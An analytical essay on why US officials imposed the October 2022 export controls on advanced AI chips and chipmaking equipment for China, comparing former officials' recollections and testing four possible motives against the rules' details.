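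The words about AGI are Perrigo's paraphrase, in an article about the race to build it. In the quoted words, Sullivan spoke only of a race. In January 2026, Tina Nguyen wrote in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* that the exercise's scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". She thus described AGI as one scenario among several, while Perrigo described it as the purpose of the whole process. Sullivan has not made the results public, so outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate.

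Neither journalist gave the month of the exercise, so it is unclear whether it took place early enough to influence the first controls, which BIS issued in October 2022. When Nguyen asked in her interview whether officials had considered that companies' interests might come to drive policy, Sullivan said the scenarios had presumed "continuity of the export control policy". This suggests that the players took the controls as given and were not using the exercise to decide whether to adopt them. It is weak evidence, though. The process may have continued well after 2022, and there was already a policy to continue before that October, since the first Trump administration had worked to keep the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China.

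Governments also rehearse events they don't expect. In the autumn of 2022, intelligence officials told President Biden there was a 50 percent chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon if its lines in Ukraine collapsed catastrophically. Sullivan recalled in the ChinaTalk interview that officials ran tabletop exercises on what would follow. They did so because the event would have been terrible and they hoped to prevent it. Officials could have rehearsed the arrival of AGI for the same reason, even if they thought it quite unlikely. No comparable official estimate of the odds of AGI has become public.

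The exercise shows that AGI was a serious subject in the White House in 2022, assuming Sullivan remembers the year correctly. Commerce, BIS's parent department, took part in it. If Commerce officials left AGI out of the October preamble, it probably wasn't because nobody in government had mentioned it.

### Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire

Chhabra has come closest to saying that officials had a bigger reason than the one they emphasised in public. He spoke to Schneider on 4 September 2025, when he was Anthropic's head of national security policy. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he recalled that language models, "and views on where that was going", had been "a big focus" in 2022. But he said "the easiest thing for people to understand at the time" was that the chips went into computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design. He said this was true, "but not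 at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls".

If officials had views on where language models were going, they must have had some kind of forecast, but Chhabra did not say what it was. He then complained that it is hard to get people to think "a year or two ahead" about a technology that improves exponentially, which suggests that he was thinking more about the next few models than about AGI.

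Schneider had already asked Chhabra how much a small probability of radical change, in the single digits or low double digits, had influenced policy. Chhabra described what Anthropic's coding model could do in 2025 but did not say how much that probability had influenced policy. He did say that Anthropic still expected "transformative capabilities over the next three years".

He has a reason to stress AI now, because his employer, Anthropic, wants strict controls and argues for them largely on the grounds that AI will soon be very powerful. That argument is stronger if the policy was about advanced AI from the start. But he mentioned language models at the Brookings event in October 2022, long before he joined the company.

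McGuire, another member of Buchanan's group, is now at the Council on Foreign Relations and was a guest on its *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. His November 2025 testimony to Congress was mostly about the leverage that chipmaking tools give the United States, an argument that doesn't depend on a particular AGI forecast. The evidence that he was thinking about AI and computing power in 2021 comes from Buchanan.

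### Alan Estevez

Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rules, recalls them as a military policy. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (21 June 2026), he said that AI would drive future military operations through autonomous systems, faster command and better logistics, and that the United States wanted to keep its advantage. He had spent much of his career buying equipment for the Pentagon, whose aim was never to send American forces into "a fair fight", and he saw access to the best chips as essentially the same as having better radar.

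Estevez said officials went through a checklist before each major control. They asked what they wanted to achieve, whether the control would achieve it, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies, and how the other country might retaliate. The aim in this case was "to slow down AI development for military applications in China". He did not mention AGI, and none of the questions on the checklist requires predicting when it will arrive.

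His time limit for the controls was based on China's chip industry. He said that a control is useful only until China can make something as good. If he had been thinking mainly about AGI, he might instead have asked whether the controls would last until AGI arrived.

Estevez's view of the diffusion rule is more surprising, because that measure looks most like a response to short timelines. He "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors" in it, but thought it set out a good method. He remembers its purpose as making foreign buyers protect their data centres against hackers, intruders and Chinese customers renting chips remotely. He did not think its main features would have reduced the number of chips sold.

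Sullivan gave Labenz a different reason for keeping most new AI computing power in the United States. He wanted to avoid depending on the Gulf for computing power as the country had once depended on it for oil. Labenz, not Sullivan, raised the worry that someone might start a self-improving AI in a Gulf data centre, and in response Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that the most advanced training should happen at home.

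Estevez and the others differ partly because of where they worked. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, which WIRED published in August 2025, reports him saying that the White House had wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored policy. Buchanan's small group worked in the White House, but BIS wrote the rule. It is quite possible that Buchanan and Chhabra supported the October 2022 controls because of where AI was going and that Estevez supported them because of radar and drones, in which case all three could be remembering correctly.

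### How well do the recollections hold up?

| Recollection | Evidence from before January 2025 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: computing power would decide the AI competition | His 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article | Strong |
| Chhabra: language models were a big focus in 2022 | His remark at Brookings in October 2022; a chip threshold that matched the A100's speed in AI training | Fairly strong |
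| Sullivan: in 2022 his team was convinced that AI would transform basically everything | His September 2022 speech, in which AI was one part of computing | Partial |
| Sullivan: he took transformative AI within a couple of years very seriously in office | His October 2024 speech | Good for 2024, thin for 2022 |
| Estevez: the aim was to slow China's military AI | The October 2022 preamble and his remarks that month | Strong |

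Buchanan thinks the weapons argument was enough to make the controls a good policy, but Chhabra doubts that export controls could do much about weapons modelling. Estimates of chip smuggling support Chhabra's view. Smugglers are thought to have brought roughly 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. If those were H100s, a weapons laboratory would have needed less than 2 percent of them to match a supercomputer as BIS defined it in 2022.

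Buchanan can still be right that the controls didn't need an assumption about AGI, but they did need the more modest assumption that large AI models would be valuable to armies and spy agencies, because smuggling can easily supply the chips for smaller models. Estevez relies on that assumption when he talks about autonomous systems and logistics. It is still a forecast about AI, and it was less obvious in 2022 than it is now.

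Hindsight is easiest to see in what they say about President Trump. Estevez recalled in 2026, after Trump had loosened the controls, that he and his colleagues had met at Stanford after leaving office and decided that this was one of the greatest risks. But Sullivan, as Nguyen noted, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that he wasn't worried about deals to loosen the controls, and he later called this a possible "failure of imagination". Both men may be reporting their own thoughts accurately, but someone who had only Estevez's account could easily conclude that Biden's team had seen the change coming. Memories of how seriously people took AI in 2022 could mislead in the same way.

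The former officials also have reputations to protect. How well the controls worked depends on their aim, and the people who designed them can choose the most flattering aim without lying. Sullivan told The Wire China that the controls were meant to give the United States a huge advantage in computing power, and by that measure he called the difference between the two countries "night and day". When an interviewer pointed out that Chinese AI companies were about even with American ones by some measures, Estevez answered that officials had never expected "a huge gap", only as big a gap as they could manage.

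Biden officials would take some risk by claiming to have foreseen AGI. They would look far-sighted if it arrived soon but foolish if it didn't, and people might ask why the preamble hadn't mentioned it. Buchanan's position avoids both problems. He says that he recognised AI's importance early and that the controls would have been right anyway, which he can maintain however quickly AI develops. He may well be right on both counts, but his 2020 article is better evidence that he recognised AI's importance early than anything he has said since.

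## What really drove the controls?

The October 2022 controls probably had more than one motive. The White House officials who designed them thought a good deal about advanced AI, while President Biden and the Pentagon seem to have agreed mainly for military reasons. Some outsiders believe the real aim was to hold back Chinese technology and industry in general. Others think the government was using its advantage in the chip supply chain while it still had one.

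### A bet on advanced AI

Graham Webster's August 2025 reconstruction for WIRED, based on interviews with more than ten former officials and experts, presents the controls as a gamble on advanced AI by a small group in the White House. In its strongest form, this reading is that a few people thought computing power would decide how capable AI became, saw that most of the government had not noticed, and wanted to limit China's supply before the technology took off.

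The most detailed support comes from a 2026 Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia. They interviewed 33 former officials and report that Biden officials considered technology restrictions essential to "win the race to artificial general intelligence". The technology team at the National Security Council (NSC) assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small action at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later.

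Suppose, for example, that American and Chinese developers start with equal computing power, and that the Americans triple theirs every year while a restriction limits the Chinese to doubling theirs. The Americans would have 2.25 times as much after two years and about 58 times as much after ten. This growing gap is a good reason to act early, but it is a stronger argument for someone who expects a long race than for someone who expects AGI in two years, when the gap would still be small.

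Chivvis and Hsia also give a reason, missing from Sullivan's 2022 speech, why a lead of two chip generations was no longer enough. Officials thought developers would soon be able to combine enough older chips to match the newest ones. If each generation doubles a chip's speed, four chips that are two generations old can do the work of one new chip. A government that badly wants a large model can pay for the extra electricity. This argument is specifically about training AI, whereas Sullivan had talked about foundational technologies in general.

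The Carnegie Endowment history is still a weak basis for saying that officials expected AGI soon. Its reference to a race to AGI is a paraphrase and gives no date. The interviewees were looking back after several years of rapid progress in AI, and Chivvis and Hsia warn of "self-aggrandizements". Their acknowledgements thank Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire but not Estevez or Kendler of BIS, so they may have heard more from the White House than from the agency that wrote the rule. Chivvis and Hsia also report that officials thought quantum computing and advanced biotechnology, like AI, were on the verge of revolutions.

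Gregory Allen had reached a similar conclusion in October 2022, before ChatGPT. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, he wrote that the administration evidently "believes the hype" about AI's potential to transform the world. He based this on the design of the chip limits, which covered only a small part of the market and which officials meant to keep fixed while chips elsewhere improved. Allen was inferring a belief from a rule, but he did so without hindsight.

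### Military denial

Officials gave military reasons in the rules, and those reasons can explain even the ban's breadth. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university then built new world-class supercomputers with banned Xeons, which it got through shell companies. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022) describes the Chinese military buying advanced AI chips in much the same way. If the military can get chips through civilian buyers, an official concerned only with China's military has to cut off those buyers too.

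The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the Pentagon was worried about how fast China's armed forces were catching up. Biden reportedly sided with the NSC because he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. His reason deserves particular weight because he made the decision.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, called the military explanation "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a reconstruction based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. He said the Chinese military will use AI for whatever it wants, whether or not China can buy the H20. Ball thinks the controls are really about ordinary business and consumer uses of AI.

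Ball questions whether the controls can work, but Biden's officials might have sincerely wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military and chosen a poor way to do it. Still, the Xeon story supports Ball as well as his opponents, because shell companies can supply a weapons laboratory much more easily than they can supply a huge AI cluster. The military explanation is therefore most convincing when it includes some of the AI bet.

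### Holding China back

China's government immediately called the controls an attempt to suppress the country's development. On 8 October 2022, the day after BIS released the rule, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of protecting its "sci-tech hegemony" (The Independent). Six days later, she said Washington was overstretching the idea of national security to "wantonly hobble" Chinese companies (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*). On 12 December, China began a formal dispute at the World Trade Organization (Office of the US Trade Representative).

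Xi Jinping made the same charge to Biden by phone in April 2024, saying that the United States was depriving China of its "legitimate right to development", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Phone call sees Joe Biden and Xi Jinping clash* (2024). Biden replied that he would keep American technology from undermining national security "without unduly limiting trade and investment". The Chinese account of the call, in Pekingnology's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone*, used one of Washington's favourite terms to criticise the measures, calling them "not 'de-risking,' but creating risks".

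Beijing's statements have been very consistent, which makes them less useful as evidence about any one rule. A Chinese analysis from the end of Biden's first year, months before the chip rule, already called high technology a main battlefield of America's "new containment strategy" (CSIS's bilingual edition of *拜登政府对华战略竞争的态势与困境*). When BIS issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, another spokesman again accused the United States of abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China" (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025)). Chinese officials would probably have said much the same about almost any chip control, though they could still be right about this one.

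Several Western critics at least partly agree with them. The economist Dani Rodrik (2022) wrote that the measures aimed at "nothing less than preventing China's rise as a high-tech power." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington Raises Stakes in War on Chinese Technology* (2022) compares the chip controls with Cold War controls on machine tools. The stated purpose of those earlier controls was to keep technology with military uses from the Soviet Union, but they also slowed its industrial growth.

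The most developed version is in *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*, from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. It treats the chip controls as part of a much wider pattern. Companies that took American chip subsidies faced limits on investing in China, and the Biden administration drafted restrictions on investment in Chinese technology and negotiated trade arrangements that left China out. Commerce Secretary Raimondo had also talked openly of wanting to "slow down China's rate of innovation". The Quincy Institute concludes that Biden wanted to keep China in "permanent subordination", though it rejects Xi's claim of all-round containment.

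This pattern is better evidence about Biden's China policy as a whole than about the chip rule, because different officials ran the other measures for different reasons. The best evidence about Biden's own views is also mixed. He told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China, according to four people who spoke to The Wire China. But on the chip controls, he told them to "use a scalpel".

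Trade continued on a large scale. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although its sales elsewhere grew faster. In 2022 Allen contrasted the rule with that year's sanctions on Russia, which were meant to cause a recession.

Denying China the chips for advanced AI would also slow down its banks, hospitals and carmakers, and officials knew that. Part of the disagreement is over whether this economic damage was the purpose of the controls, as critics hold, or a side effect justified by national security, as officials treated it. The rule would look much the same in either case. A better test would be whether officials turned down an option that offered the same security with less damage to China's economy, and no such choice has come to light.

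### Using an advantage while it lasted

Officials may have targeted chips partly because the United States was able to restrict their supply. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," Chris McGuire told The Wire China, describing his work for the National Security Commission on AI before he joined the NSC. The first Trump administration had since shown, in its campaign against Huawei, that foreign direct product rules could stop a foundry in Taiwan from supplying a Chinese company. During the transition, Biden's future technology officials were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. The plan was later extended to AI chips.

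Allen described the finished policy as four "chokeholds", each of which closed a way around the one before:

1. China could not buy the best AI chips.
2. If it designed its own, it would need design software from three companies based largely in the United States, and no foundry abroad could make the chips for it.
3. If it tried to make them at home, it would need American chipmaking machines.
4. If it tried to build those machines, it would need American components.

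Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that the US government was "strangling" large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". His analysis therefore also supports the critics who think the aim was to hold China back.

This kind of advantage does not last. Sheehan expected the controls to be devastating for one to three years, but he expected China to start finding other suppliers over the following four to ten years, partly because foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts. He warned that the American share of the world satellite market had fallen from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later, after Washington restricted exports.

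He also explains why earlier governments had hesitated. As long as Chinese chip designers could use the best foundries in Taiwan, they had little reason to work with weaker Chinese ones. Chinese foundries bought foreign machines, so Chinese toolmakers had few good customers to learn from. Selling to China therefore kept its industry dependent, but also let it buy excellent chips. Biden's officials gave up some of the future leverage from that dependence in exchange for a large immediate effect.

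The advantage helps to explain the timing. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it and while China's own chipmaking was still limited, according to The Wire China. The advantage may also explain why the first sweeping controls were on chips and not on biotechnology, which officials considered comparably important. But McGuire's chokepoint only made the controls possible, and officials still needed a reason to impose them, whether that was AI, missiles or China's economy.

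### Do the rules fit any of these motives?

If a single motive had shaped the controls, their details should fit it. The table compares five features of the controls with what each motive would likely have produced.

| Feature | Bet on AI | Military denial | Holding China back | Using an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits of 2022 covered only powerful chips with very fast links | Expected, since large training clusters need both | Partly expected; fits military AI better than weapons simulation | Surprising, since most chips stayed on sale | Either way |
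| H20 needed no licence until April 2025 | Surprising, unless only training mattered | Surprising | Surprising | Either way |
| High-bandwidth memory stayed uncontrolled until December 2024 | Surprising | Somewhat surprising | Surprising | Less surprising, since the best suppliers were foreign |
| Wide limits on chipmaking equipment | Expected for processors, not for flash memory | Partly expected | Expected | Expected |
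| First rule came out eight weeks before ChatGPT | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |

The limit on the speed of links between chips is the best evidence that the controls were a bet on AI. Fast links are of little use in a missile or a games console, but they are essential when thousands of chips train one model. The limit also fits the worry about older chips that Chivvis and Hsia describe, because a developer can combine many weaker chips effectively only if they exchange data quickly. A government that mainly wanted to damage Chinese industry could have done far more harm by restricting ordinary phone and laptop chips.

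Nvidia's large sales of the H20 chip to China in 2024 are hard to reconcile with any serious attempt to deny China computing power. The most likely explanation is that officials were focused on training in 2023 and underestimated how much it would matter to run finished models well. That mistake would still be consistent with officials having AI in mind. Former Biden officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have restricted the H20.

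Bargaining may also explain such gaps. In 2023, officials argued for months over how powerful a chip Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Commerce proposed allowing a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and the three other agencies involved refused. Thresholds set through such a dispute may not exactly match any participant's motive.

Leaving high-bandwidth memory out of the 2022 controls was a clearer mistake, as Buchanan has since acknowledged. Officials may have left it out partly because the leading suppliers were foreign, so controlling it was likely to cause more trouble with allies. An official who thought AGI was imminent might have accepted that trouble.

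The equipment limits went further than a bet on AI strictly required. They covered processes at 16 or 14 nanometres, which Intel had used since 2014, while Nvidia's A100 was made on a 7-nanometre process. Allen thought the government was trying to close the 14-nanometre production line of SMIC, China's largest foundry, and push the country below its existing level. But a bet on AI could still explain the 14-nanometre limit. SMIC had reportedly begun shipping 7-nanometre chips that summer, using less efficient methods than its foreign rivals, so a limit set at 7 nanometres might have come too late. This explanation doesn't work for flash memory, which has little to do with training AI. The limit on flash is the best evidence in the rule for a broader aim, either a general lead or a weaker Chinese industry.

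The rule predates ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't have prompted the controls. The Carnegie Endowment dates the first plan even earlier, to late 2021, and Sullivan is said to have asked at a Christmas party that year why the United States shouldn't use the same tool on Russia if it was planning to use it on China. But the rule's date is little help in identifying which of the four motives drove the controls, because none of them depended on ChatGPT and any could have produced a rule before it.

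### Why officials with different motives could agree

Three officials could support blocking China from buying the A100 for different reasons. One might expect AI to transform warfare and the economy, another might worry about hypersonic missiles, and the third might want American chip companies to stay ahead. They wouldn't have to settle, or even discuss, which of them is right. They would disagree only about borderline cases, such as a memory chip that matters for phones but not for missiles. Arguments over those cases are therefore better evidence of motive than the rule they all supported.

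The Biden administration was divided over how strict the controls should be. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC, Pentagon, State Department and Energy Department wanted strict controls, while the Treasury, Commerce and the trade representative's office were more cautious. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology. They expected China to catch up anyway, and thought that cutting it off would only speed up its own chip industry. The NSC replied that Xi was already trying to replace American technology, so selling China more of it would not keep the country dependent for long. Lutnick and Sacks made a case very close to Yellen and Adeyemo's when they argued for selling the H20 in 2025.

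In this account of the dispute, officials argued about how fast China could build its own chips and what leverage was worth, not about when AGI would arrive. The AI bet may have been the reason the NSC team cared so much, but the team does not seem to have had to persuade others of it to win the argument.

A coalition also tends to publish reasons that all its members can accept. The military case was true, if incomplete, didn't depend on believing in scaling laws, and fit the usual wording of export control law. It would therefore likely dominate the preamble whether or not AI was the designers' main concern. Its dominance doesn't mean they were hiding something, since they could have believed both reasons and published the one that would persuade more people.

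Different motives may have mattered at different stages. There might have been no detailed plan to restrict AI chips without a few people who cared about computing power, and Biden might not have approved the plan without a military case. China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 then made it easier to act. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger", and The Wire China quotes a former official who said it created an "enabling environment". Both sources are anonymous and could be the same person.

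The Rhodium Group's *Running Target* suggests two more ordinary influences: frustration with allies who were slow to restrict their own exports, and a wish to look tougher on China than the Republicans. Either could help explain why the United States acted first and alone, but not why BIS set a limit of 600 gigabytes a second.

### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful document would be an internal technology strategy paper that the NSC's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials, approved in the summer of 2021. That was more than a year before the rule, so hindsight can't have affected it. If the AI bet was the main motive, the paper should estimate how much computing power future models would need, and perhaps when they would become dangerous or decisive. If the aim was to deny chips to China's military, it should name weapons programmes and the chips they used.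 If the aim was to hold China back, it should count lost Chinese growth or market share as a benefit. If the plan was built around the supply chain, it should estimate how long China would need to replace American machines.

The paper may well do all of these things, in which case the records of the disputes would be more revealing. If Treasury officials attacked forecasts of AI progress, those forecasts must have been an important part of the case. The memorandum to Biden would show which reasons his advisers expected to convince him. Working papers on the thresholds could show whether officials started from the computing needs of a large model or copied the A100's specifications.

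Licence decisions would also be a good test, because they show what worried officials about actual buyers. An official who expected AI to become very powerful would be most reluctant to approve a huge cluster for a Chinese internet company with no known military customers, while one focused on weapons would worry more about a few hundred chips for a university with ties to a missile programme.

Most of this material will be hard to get. The public can start requesting Biden's White House records in January 2030, five years after he left office, but classified papers can stay closed much longer. ECRA keeps most licence applications confidential. Congress can release licence records, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did on 19 November 2026 with the recent approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips. It could ask for the older files too.
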